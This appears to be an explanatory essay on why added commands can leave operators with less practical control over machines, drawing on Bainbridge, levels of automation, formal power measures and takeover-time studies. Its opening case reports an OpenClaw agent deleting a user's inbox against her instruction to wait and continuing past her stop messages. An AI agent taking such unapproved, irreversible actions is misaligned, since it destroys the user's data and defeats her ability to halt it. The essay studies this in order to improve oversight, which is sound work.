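# Why operators can hold more options over a machine and still control it less

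## Options an operator holds and options an operator can use

Human control of automated systems is a field of engineering and psychology that studies how people direct, correct or stop machines that do most of their work unaided. In the usual arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, a computer runs the process for stretches at a time while an operator (a pilot, a driver, a clinician, the user of an AI agent) sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Since the 1970s, human factors researchers have studied what operators manage to do in that position. Researchers in artificial intelligence have separately tried to define power mathematically, for example as empowerment, the amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into what it later observes. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same machine, because a new mode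 or override adds to what the operator may do, but the operator may still lack the time, skill or information to use it.

### A stop command that went unused

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched an AI agent empty her personal inbox and could not stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's accounts and runs commands on their computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026), a programmer, transcribed her screenshot on his weblog. One line among the agent's commands begins "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and makes an exception for a keep list. At 6:00 PM Yue asked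 the agent what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, then she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, reports the loss of hundreds of emails. The story rests on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer (2026) treated it as unverified.

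Her explanation, which Willison also reproduces, was that the software had lost her instruction to wait. A language model works from a context window, a limited store of recent text. Her inbox was large enough to fill it, so the program compressed the earlier contents into a summary, a step called compaction, and the summary left out the instruction.

OpenClaw did have a stop command. As commenters told Yue afterwards, sending the single word "stop" as its own message would have aborted the run, but she had worded her orders differently each time. The program already recognised a short list of stop words, which the developers lengthened within a day or two. Version 2026.2.24-beta.1 added "stop openclaw", "please stop", "do not do that" and several others, along with stop words in other languages and a tolerance for exclamation marks (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists twenty English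 phrases. By default, any other message that a user sends during a run is added to the work under way at the next "model boundary", roughly the next point at which the program consults the language model. For background processes, the FAQ suggests asking the agent to kill them.

The longer list probably helps, since a frightened person is more likely to type one of twenty phrases than one of the few that worked before. But all twenty trigger the same abort, and none shows the user that an earlier order is gone or slows the deletions while she works out what is happening.

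Yue had more commands over her mail than an ordinary mail program offers, because she could tell an agent in plain English, from another room, to search, sort and clear it in bulk. For several minutes, though, she had less control over it than someone with no agent, whose messages stay put until that person deletes them.

*Formal options* are the actions and outcomes that a system's design and rules make available to the operator, whether or not the operator could bring them about in practice. *Exercisable control* is the set of outcomes that an operator can reliably bring about with the time, skill and information they have. On the evening in question, stopping the agent by message was a formal option for Yue but was outside her exercisable control.

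The control operators can exercise also includes options the designers did not list. Yue's remedy, killing the processes at the keyboard, was not one of the agent's chat commands. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a larger case from a 1996 study of operating rooms. Anaesthetic teams found that the standard set-up of a new patient monitor did not let them follow fast changes in blood pressure, so before each procedure they relabelled the channels and rebuilt the display by hand. They came to call this the "normal" screen, though a count of the monitor's official functions would not have included it. Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that systems mostly work because people adapt around the design, and they fault their own discipline for treating that adaptability as a defect.

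### Bainbridge's argument

The general explanation for cases like Yue's is four decades older than OpenClaw and comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Strauch's 2017 tribute, which borrows the paper's title, places it in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators found operator error in the accident, and managers, designers and regulators called for taking people out of such systems altogether. Bainbridge took the opposite view. She pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not think how to automate. This usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and she argues that automation undermines the operator's ability to do either.

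She begins with manual skill. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, starting with the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Such a person has to wait for the plant's response after each action, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong and calls for unusual actions, so the job then needs someone who is more skilled and less busy than average.

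Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall more quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing what happens, so they mostly don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, skills that their successors would not have.

To use an option, an operator also needs to know the current state of the process. An operator in control keeps a mental picture of it, made up less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions that will be useful in the next few minutes. This picture takes time to form. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called by an alarm to an automated plant doesn't have that time, and has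 to act on minimal information if the situation is urgent. Later researchers describe such a person as *out of the loop*, meaning that they have been monitoring rather than controlling and have lost touch with the state of the process.

Bainbridge thought the operator could not avoid this by watching closely all along, citing the vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to monitor the source, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the attention problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The U.S. National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the same kind of job as one of very high responsibility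 with very little to do.

Even if their attention never lapsed, operators monitoring a computer would face what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The computer was installed because it decides better and faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so nobody can check its decisions one by one as they happen. At most, the operator can judge whether they look acceptable overall. But if management installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, there is little reason to trust the operator's judgement of its decisions.

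She concludes that automating a process, paradoxically, gives the operator a task that only someone already in direct control could do. What she calls perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automatic systems, whose operators rarely need to intervene, may therefore require the most spending on operator training.

In 1983, some steps of this argument had more evidence behind them than others. Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own. The half-hour limit on attention came from laboratory work, and the quarter to half an hour before a shift was an observation about working practice. The comparison of smooth and oscillating control was between experienced and inexperienced operators. It did not follow the same people as their skill declined, so it is better evidence for what decline would look like than for how fast it happens. Strauch adds a result from Christopher Wickens and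 Colin Kessel that is more directly relevant to the paradox. They found that people detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring automation that controlled it.

She did not claim that automation always reduces control. She cites an experiment by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young in which manual control gave better results on a single control loop, but an autopilot did better in the crowded environment of a cockpit simulator. In another experiment, pilots with an autopilot reported planning further ahead during aircraft emergencies, apparently because it freed them to think. Help with one task can leave the operator more time and attention for another. Whether a particular addition gives the operator more control or less depends on the workload, the speed of the process and what happens when the addition fails.

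### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Designers still use its ten-level scale of how much a machine leaves to its operator. At the first level the person does everything. At the second the computer offers a full set of alternatives, at the third a short list, and at the fourth a single recommendation. At the fifth it carries out the recommendation if the person approves. At the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. At the seventh it acts first and always informs the person afterwards. At the eighth it informs the person only on request, and at the ninth only when its own program calls for it. At the tenth it acts without regard to the person.

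At both the fifth and sixth levels, the operator can allow or prevent the action, so a list of formal options would be the same for each. But if the operator does nothing, because they are distracted, confused or slow, the action is blocked at the fifth level and goes ahead at the sixth. A veto with a deadline is useful only to an operator who can notice the proposal, understand it and respond in time, and the scale does not account for whether they can.

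The scale has another limitation, which is that one machine can sit high on it at one stage of a task and low at another. Sheridan himself helped to address this in 2000, when he, Raja Parasuraman and Wickens split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Yue's arrangement shows why the stages matter. She let the agent read and analyse her mail freely, but asked for something like level four or five for acting on it. After compaction, the agent behaved as if at level seven, deleting messages and posting its commands to the chat as it went. Nobody had chosen that change, and there was no signal that it had happened.

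### Four gaps between having an option and using it

Bainbridge's argument and the OpenClaw case point to four conditions that can leave an operator holding options they cannot use. A designer would have to change something different to address each one.

The first is a shortage of time. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign that intervention is needed and the moment it can no longer help. The *time required* is what the operator needs to notice, diagnose, choose and act. Bainbridge sorted failures by how the two compare. Manual shutdown is workable when the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator thinks. When a failure is somewhat faster, operators can still respond if they have practiced on a realistic simulator until the response is automatic. She saw no role for the operator in failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. Those need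 a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. In Yue's inbox, the time budget ran out batch by batch, since each deletion ended the chance to save those messages but not the rest.

*Skill decay* is the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice. Bainbridge recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator where that was impractical, though she conceded that they can't use a simulator to practice for a fault nobody has foreseen. Yue had a related problem. She had run the agent for weeks on a test inbox, where it behaved, and admitted she had grown overconfident. She had never needed an exact stop word, so she had never developed the skill of using one.

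An *opaque state* is a condition of the machine that affects what a command will do and that the operator cannot readily see. The missing instruction was an opaque state. Bainbridge describes an industrial version in which the automatic controller hides a developing fault by compensating for it. The readings stay near normal until the controller can no longer correct the fault, and the operator then takes over a plant that is already out of control. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously" and monitor for unusual corrections as well as unusual readings.

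*Override latency* is the delay between when an operator commands a machine to stop or change and when the command takes effect. It can be long even when the command is correct. The National Research Council noted that a process plant may respond only minutes or hours after an operator acts. In OpenClaw, the delay depends on the wording of the command, because a recognised stop phrase triggers an abort, while any other message waits for the next model boundary.

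Time ties the four together. If *B* is the time budget, *R* the time required and *L* the override latency, an intervention can succeed only if

*R* + *L* ≤ *B*.

Suppose a system at the sixth level starts a task thirty seconds after proposing it. If the operator needs twenty seconds to notice and understand the proposal, and the veto takes another fifteen to reach the machine, the veto arrives five seconds late, although either delay alone would fit within the window. Skill decay and opaque states both tend to lengthen *R*. They can also cause an operator to fail with time to spare, if the person no longer knows the right action or picks one suited to a different state of the machine. The inequality is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

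Designers can address *B* directly by slowing the machine down. Bainbridge wrote that if an operator is to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a rate the operator can follow, even where this is not the most efficient way to run the process.

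## Formal measures of power and why added machinery raises them

Economists and computer scientists have built formal measures of freedom and power, but none of these measures includes any of the three quantities in that inequality. One family counts the options an agent has. Another averages how well the agent could do across many possible goals. The third, empowerment, measures information. Their inventors wanted to compare people's opportunities, predict how AI agents would behave, or explain what animals do when they have no particular task, not to measure how much control a pilot or an inbox owner has. When a designer adds a command and leaves the old ones working, each measure of the operator's power rises or stays level.

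### Counting the options

Welfare economists call the set of options open to a person a menu, or opportunity set. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms, which Foster (2010) restates in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*:

- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
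- A menu of two options offers strictly more freedom than a menu holding only one of the two.
- If the same new option joins two menus, or the same option leaves both, the ranking of the two menus stays as it was.

Ranking menus by their number of options is the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three axioms. By the first axiom, a menu holding only "carry on" ties with one holding only "stop". Adding "pause" to both preserves the tie, and swapping options one at a time in this way shows that any two menus of equal size tie. The second axiom ranks "stop" and "pause" together above "stop" alone. Adding the same further options to each side then shows that every menu ranks above any menu with one fewer option. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle".

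Foster relaxed the axioms to see which of them produces the result. If a second option is allowed to add nothing, the only new ranking is one in which all menus tie. If he also keeps only the half of the third axiom that concerns adding options, he gets rankings that count options up to some ceiling and no further. A ceiling would suit operators a little better, since the twentieth command on a crowded panel could then add nothing. But no menu in this family loses freedom by growing, because both the weak and strong forms of the second axiom rule that out. Foster points out that the other two axioms fit equally well with a ranking in which every extra option reduces freedom, so the theorem assumes that more options mean more freedom.

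The economist Amartya Sen objects that counting options ignores what they are worth to the person choosing. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* credits him with the idea that a person's freedom depends on the value of the available alternatives, and with starting a large literature that ranks menus by preference. His objection applies mainly to the first axiom, which ranks a menu holding only "stop" equal to one holding only "delete everything". Foster accepts that an observer who knows nothing about the options can do little except count them, but he thinks that when the person's preferences are known, defenders of the axiom should explain why they ignore them.

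A ranking based on preferences can also mislead if it considers only the best option. In Foster's example, Jill is a graduate who most wants to be a civil engineer, so a menu holding only civil engineering ranks equal to one that also offers many other attractive careers. But if Jill is unsure what she wants, the wider menu is worth more to her. In 1995 Kenneth Arrow proposed giving a probability to each preference a person might turn out to have, and using those probabilities to average the value of the menu's best option. Foster notes that this average can rank menus by size again if every ordering of the options is equally likely.

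Some philosophers doubt that a larger menu always offers at least as much freedom. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* lists five plausible conditions on the value of choice, including that adding an option never lowers it, and argues that they cannot all hold. Suppose operators disagree over whether "pause" or "slow down" is better, but all prefer "undo" to either. The choice between "pause" and "slow down" has some value because reasonable people differ over which is better, and adding "undo" cannot reduce that value. But "undo" alone offers no choice, so it has no such value, and adding two options that everybody ranks below it cannot create any. The menu of three would then both have value and have none. At least one condition must be rejected, possibly the one about adding options.

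### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define a measure called POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to know whether AI agents that pursue their goals perfectly would tend to seek control over their surroundings. They use "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so money gives a person power and physical restraint takes it away.

They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. For a starting state *s* and a reward function *r*, let *V*(*s*, *γ*) be the total reward that the best possible policy would collect, where the discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count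 for less. Then

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × the average of [*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *r*(*s*)] over many reward functions.

The formula subtracts *r*(*s*) because the agent cannot influence where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck permanently in one state, such as one that has been shut down, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states takes the better one, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. With three such states POWER is 3/4, and with *k* it is *k*/(*k* + 1). Under these rewards, POWER ranks sets of final states in the same order as counting them does, though each added state raises POWER by less than the one before.

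With other rewards, the ranking can differ. If only being shut down is rewarded, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove their result for "most" reward distributions in a specific sense. Given any distribution, they consider every version of it made by reshuffling which states get which rewards. If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, then at least as many versions give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less.

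POWER partly answers Sen's objection. Its score reflects what an option is worth, but averages that worth over goals the person may not have. Someone who only ever wants to archive or keep old mail would still score higher if given a command that forwards it all to a stranger.

### Information from actions to observations

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is meant to measure preparedness without reference to any goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open their survey, *Empowerment*, by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, which the researchers interpret as a preference for being prepared.

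The number comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If *A* is the agent's action and *S′* is what its sensors register afterwards, the mutual information between them is

*I*(*A*; *S′*) = *H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*),

where *H*(*S′*) is the uncertainty about the sensor reading, in bits, and *H*(*S′* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways of spreading probability across the actions:

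empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S′*).

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. Here the channel runs from what the agent does to what it later senses.

When every action has one certain outcome, an agent's empowerment is log₂ *k*, where *k* is the number of distinct readings it can bring about. Two readings give 1 bit, three give 1.58 and eight give 3. In Klyubin and colleagues' first example, an agent in a grid maze can step in four directions or stay put. It has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, but even with no walls they end on at most 61 different squares. Its empowerment is therefore at most 5.93 bits, and walls lower it further.

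Empowerment also accounts for unreliable machinery. If "carry on" always works but "stop" takes effect only half the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.32 bits.

Turner and colleagues criticize the score on two grounds. First, someone has to choose how many steps ahead to look, and in one small environment the score alternates depending on whether that number is even or odd. Second, the usual version depends only on the final observation, so two states can score equally even when one allows far more control over what happens along the way. This would matter to an inbox owner, since a message may be gone well before the last observation.

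### Why an added command cannot lower the score

If a designer adds one command and every existing command keeps its effects, the number of commands rises by one. Under any reward function, the policy that was best before is still available and earns the same amount, so the best policy now earns at least as much. POWER averages over reward functions, so it cannot fall. (If the command opens up new states, the rewards on the old ones must keep their probabilities.) Empowerment cannot fall either, because the old probability distribution over commands is still possible, with probability zero on the new command, and it carries the same information as before.

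Suppose a machine has two reliable commands, "run" and "stop", which give its operator a capacity of 1 bit. The designer then adds a useless third command, "auto", which leaves the machine running or stopped at random with equal chances. The capacity is still 1 bit, which an operator reaches by using "run" and "stop" equally often and never pressing "auto". An operator who pressed all three buttons equally often would convey two thirds of a bit. That would also be the operator's effective empowerment, a variant of the measure that does not maximize over how often each button is pressed.

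The argument fails if the addition changes what the old commands do. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, show one way this can happen. They model several agents that act on the same system. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own sensors, and the actions of the others reach those sensors as interference. With a single action and a single sensor, their formula reduces to

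½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power).

An operator whose signal power is 3, against sensor noise of 1, has 1 bit of empowerment. If a machine acting on its own initiative adds interference of 2, the operator has half a bit. Shah and colleagues also simulated two agents joined by a tendon, each maximising its own empowerment. The agents cooperated when their strengths were similar, and otherwise the stronger one dominated. Both were programs that chose without error or delay, so the simulation shows what follows from the formula but not how a person would fare.

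New machinery can therefore raise or lower these scores. They can fall when a machine acts without being asked, but not when it only adds commands the operator may ignore. An AI agent with access to a mailbox both offers commands and acts unasked, so a designer who models only its commands will see the gain in the operator's score and miss any loss.

### Perfect choice, known state and no time to think

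An optimiser can ignore a useless command, but a person may not know it is useless and may pick it. All three families assume that this does not happen. Foster mentions Walter Bossert's criticism that Pattanaik and Xu take people to be in complete control of their choices, so that they cannot bring about an undesirable option by accident. Foster adds in a note that a larger menu offers a better opportunity only if the extra options have positive value and the added burden of deciding does not outweigh the benefit.

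Foster also describes how rankings by preference change when someone else makes the selection. Suppose a menu has two options worth 1 and 0.8, and a designer adds a third worth 0.1. For a person who always takes the best option, the menu is still worth 1. If the choice is random, the menu's average value falls from 0.9 to 0.63. If an enemy chooses, its value falls from 0.8 to 0.1. An operator who is in a hurry or misreads a label is probably somewhere between the perfect chooser and chance, so the extra option can harm that operator.

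Turner and colleagues describe the same difficulty with lottery tickets. Any given person could follow a policy that buys the winning ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win. In an appendix, they replace the best possible policy with a function called pol, which gives the best policy the agent knows about.

Their example has five final states and a number of actions equal to 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to each of two final states. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to the fifth. With evenly spread rewards, ordinary POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left, because the right has more outcomes. An agent that learns by trial and error would never find the two special actions, so its power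 is only 1/2 on the right, compared with 2/3 on the left, even though the right has more options.

From the starting point, the revised score is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows how to reach three of the final states, and 5/6 for one that can reach all five. Learning therefore raises the score without any change to the environment. The proof that added commands do no harm does not apply to the revised score, since a new command may lead the agent to act worse. Someone still has to specify pol, and the example does not explain how to find it for a particular person.

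Another assumption is that the agent knows what state it is in. In a Markov decision process, a policy chooses each action based on the current state. *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices* (2005) gives axioms for ranking menus when a person does not fully know what some of the options are like. The work on empowerment goes further and measures how much empowerment an agent loses by not knowing its state. Salge and colleagues compare an agent that knows the exact state, one that knows only a rough context (such as north or south of a landmark), and one that knows nothing about the state. On average, the first has at least as much empowerment as the second, and the second at least as much as the third. The third can have none while the first has plenty, for example when two buttons swap effects depending on a hidden mode. Most applications report the figure for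 a known state, which is the most favorable of the three.

The empowerment horizon counts steps of the model, and the discount rate in POWER makes later rewards worth less, but neither accounts for the seconds a person spends deciding. In the earlier example of the thirty-second veto window, a careful model of the machine would include the fifteen seconds the veto takes to reach it. A veto sent at once would arrive with half the window left, so the operator would get a full bit of empowerment for having it. But the model doesn't describe the person, so it omits the twenty seconds the operator needs to notice and understand the proposal. With that delay, the veto arrives five seconds too late.

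Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They list both as future work. The assumptions are reasonable for their question of what a very capable agent would do, but cause problems when someone applies the same formula to a tired human.

### Blocked options and unusable ones

The measures detect some losses of control but not others. If Jill's society bars women from civil engineering, as in one version of Foster's example, a count of her options falls by one. The count doesn't change if engineering stays open to her but she has never heard of it.

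A small version of the inbox case shows the same difference for an operator. The user chooses once, and the outcome is final. "Carry on" deletes the old mail and "stop" keeps it. The POWER figures assume that the rewards for each outcome are independent and uniformly distributed.

| Situation | Commands counted | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carry on" and "stop" both work | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
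| The designer adds "archive", with its own outcome | 3 | 3/4 | 1.58 bits |
| The designer adds "please stop" as another wording of "stop" | 3 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| The software rejects "stop" | 1 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| "Stop" works, but the user doesn't know the wording | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |

In the last two rows the mail is deleted whatever the user wants. All three scores fall when the software rejects "stop", which reduces the user's formal options. None of them changes when the user can't find the word, which reduces only exercisable control.

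The row for "please stop" has the opposite error. OpenClaw's longer list of stop words probably helped users somewhat, but POWER and empowerment don't rise, because the list adds no new outcome. The count of options does rise, but adding twenty phrases in a language the user can't read would raise it just as much.

These errors would matter if a machine's goal were to raise a person's score. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which software that increases a human's empowerment behaves helpfully and software that reduces it behaves like an adversary. Shah and colleagues define an "altruistic" agent as one that picks whatever action most increases another agent's empowerment. Such an assistant would be right to unblock a command for its user, but it could also raise the score by adding modes and settings that the user never has time to learn.

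### What the operator can see

Of the three families, only empowerment in its original form depends on what the agent perceives. Its channel ends at the agent's own sensors, so an effect that the agent cannot sense contributes nothing. Suppose a stop command is perfectly reliable, but the operator's screen displays "working" whether or not the command has taken effect. The operator's empowerment through that screen is zero bits. If the designer makes the screen display "stopped" when the command takes effect, that empowerment rises to one bit.

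Not every later version of empowerment keeps this feature. Shah and colleagues include a sensor, a matrix that selects which parts of the world's state the agent observes. If the matrix selects everything, empowerment measures influence over the full state, and the operator with the uninformative screen scores one bit, the same as an operator who can see the result. Measures of how actions affect world states therefore don't account for opacity, and neither does POWER, whose rewards depend directly on states.

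Even the original captures only part of what an operator cannot see. It reflects whether the result of an action is visible afterwards, but not whether the operator knew enough beforehand to choose the right action. Yue could see the deletions on her phone but not that the agent had lost her instruction. The modeller can account for this gap in knowledge only by using the version for an agent that doesn't know its state.

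The modeller also has to decide where the sensor is. If it is the screen, everything displayed counts as perceived, including numbers that Bainbridge's log-keepers might write down without taking in. Adding sensors can never reduce the capacity, because the agent could ignore the extra readings, just as it could ignore extra commands. On that model, a control room with four hundred alarms sounding at once gives its operator at least as much empowerment as one with four.

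## Experiments on how long people need to choose and take over

An operator facing four hundred alarms has to work out which one to answer, and none of the formal measures includes the time that takes. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have measured how long people take to choose. More recently, engineers have measured how long drivers take to resume control of a car that has been driving itself. Both kinds of experiment give values for *R*, the time required, in the inequality *R* + *L* ≤ *B*.

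### Choosing from a longer menu

In 1885 a German researcher named Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and lift one when a numeral appeared. The Arabic numerals 1 to 5 stood for the fingers of the right hand, and the Roman numerals I to V for those of the left. According to *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review, William Hick drew on both Merkel's data and his own for the relation now called Hick's law. In Hick's experiment, published in 1952, between two and ten lamps flashed in random order and participants pressed the matching key. Their reaction times grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four added about as much time as going from four to eight.

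*Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives the version now in common use:

*T* = *T*₀ + *a* log₂ *N*.

*N* is the number of equally likely alternatives, *a* is the time each bit of choice takes, and *T*₀ is the time for everything that doesn't depend on the number of alternatives, such as seeing the signal and moving a finger. (Hick used *N* + 1, counting the absence of a signal as one more possibility.) In 1953 Ray Hyman repeated the experiment with the choices measured in bits and found that reaction time rose linearly with the number of bits. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey by two biologists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), puts his rate at about 5 bits a second, or 0.2 seconds a bit.

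Suppose an operator has 3 seconds between a machine's first alarm and the point of no return, and any command takes 1 second to work. The operator needs 1.1 seconds to notice the alarm and see what is wrong. Let *T*₀ be 0.2 seconds and *a* be 0.2 seconds per bit. The last column of the table gives the operator's empowerment if every command works, each has its own outcome, and the model leaves out the operator's delay.

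| Commands | Time to choose and press | Total time used | Margin | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 s | 2.5 s | 0.5 s to spare | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.6 s | 2.7 s | 0.3 s to spare | 2 bits |
| 8 | 0.8 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s to spare | 3 bits |
| 16 | 1.0 s | 3.1 s | 0.1 s late | 4 bits |
| 32 | 1.2 s | 3.3 s | 0.3 s late | 5 bits |

Empowerment goes on rising after the average operator has begun to miss the deadline. (Hick stopped at ten lamps, so the last two rows extrapolate.)

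The effect in this example is also small. Going from 2 commands to 32 adds 0.8 seconds, which would hardly matter if the operator had half a minute. The delay predicted by Hick's law can change the outcome only when the operator has a few seconds and something else has already used most of them.

Hick's law also describes an easy case, since his participants knew which key went with which lamp. Someone who doesn't know the menu has to read it, and reading time grows in proportion to the menu's length. Zheng and Meister give 28 to 45 characters a second as an ordinary reading speed. At that rate, a list of twenty stop phrases averaging fifteen characters takes 7 to 11 seconds to read, which is longer than most of the warnings in the driving experiments below.

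*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites research finding that Hick's law holds only for unpractised people, and that well-trained people respond equally fast however many choices they have. This supports Bainbridge's advice to drill operators on fast failures until the response is automatic. But operators may still be slow to choose emergency commands they have rarely or never used.

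In most studies of Hick's law, a person with a longer menu also meets each item less often and less recently. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* (van 't Wout, 2017) held frequency and recency constant for some of the items. The effect of menu size on those items shrank by about two-thirds but did not disappear. Most of the delay in the usual experiments may therefore come from weaker memory for each item, and the rest from the number of alternatives. A designer who adds commands to a panel will usually increase both kinds of delay, because the operator also practices each command less.

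Researchers have also long disputed what the law means. Hick thought that it revealed the capacity of a communication channel in Shannon's sense. Donald Laming replied, in a passage that *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes, that this "will not wash". Shannon's theorem relies on a sender who can encode many signals together, whereas people in these experiments receive them one at a time. Laming's objection is to the explanation, so it doesn't affect the measured times or the table, which depends only on the fitted constants.

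### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister included Hick's and Hyman's results in a much wider survey and concluded that human behaviour carries about ten bits of information a second. Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist transmits about ten bits a second. The typist slows down sharply when copying random letters.

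The rates for other activities are within a factor of about five. One record-holder in blindfold cubing inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the rate was roughly 12 bits a second. The champion at memorising binary digits managed about 5 bits a second, and a professional player of the video game StarCraft about 10. The highest rates are 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising drawings of objects. The biologists compare these rates with the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in a single eye, which they estimate at 1.6 billion bits a second.

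The rate depends on what counts as a different action. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. Hitting a key slightly harder does not change the text, so it adds nothing to the rate. A rate would be hard to define for activities with no agreed set of outcomes, such as dancing, an example Zheng and Meister mention.

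*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the number contested and gives other estimates, including about 52 bits a second for cognition and 35 for speech, but all of them are in the tens. For someone supervising a machine, the disagreement matters less than the fact that the machine may act faster than any of these rates. The veto window in the earlier example gave the operator fifteen seconds, which at ordinary reading speed is enough to read 420 to 675 characters of the machine's explanation, with no time left to think about it.

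The figure is also a rate for people already engaged in a task. Zheng and Meister mostly use examples of experts working at or near their best, and they point out that people seldom reach their capacity in ordinary life. Caltech's account of the work quotes them as saying that humans need ten bits a second "only in worst-case situations", because the world they live in usually changes more slowly. An operator's worst cases, though, occur when the machine hands over control.

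We cannot work out from a rate how soon the first useful action will come. A driver's choice between braking, swerving left, swerving right and carrying on involves two bits of information, which would take 0.2 seconds at ten bits a second, or 0.4 seconds at Hyman's slower rate. Drivers who take over from an automated car need several times as long.

### Taking over from an automated car

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound, a light or a vibration. Researchers typically define takeover time as the time from that request (or from the hazard, if there is no request) until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The time budget is how long the driver has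 before the automation reaches its limit or the car hits something.

*Take over!* (2013), an influential simulator study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, compared two warning times with each other and with ordinary manual driving, using a moving platform. Drivers given the shorter warning decided and reacted faster, but their reactions were generally worse. Drivers coming out of automation also did worse than those who had driven manually throughout. In a later experiment, Gold and Klaus Bengler gave drivers warnings of five or seven seconds. The drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 and 0.9 seconds respectively, so the two extra seconds of warning barely delayed the first glance.

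The time people need therefore depends on how much they have, so an engineer cannot measure it once and subtract it from the budget. People act faster but less well when time is short, and more slowly when they have time to spare. Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 earlier studies and found that drivers with budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds took over after an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the time available.

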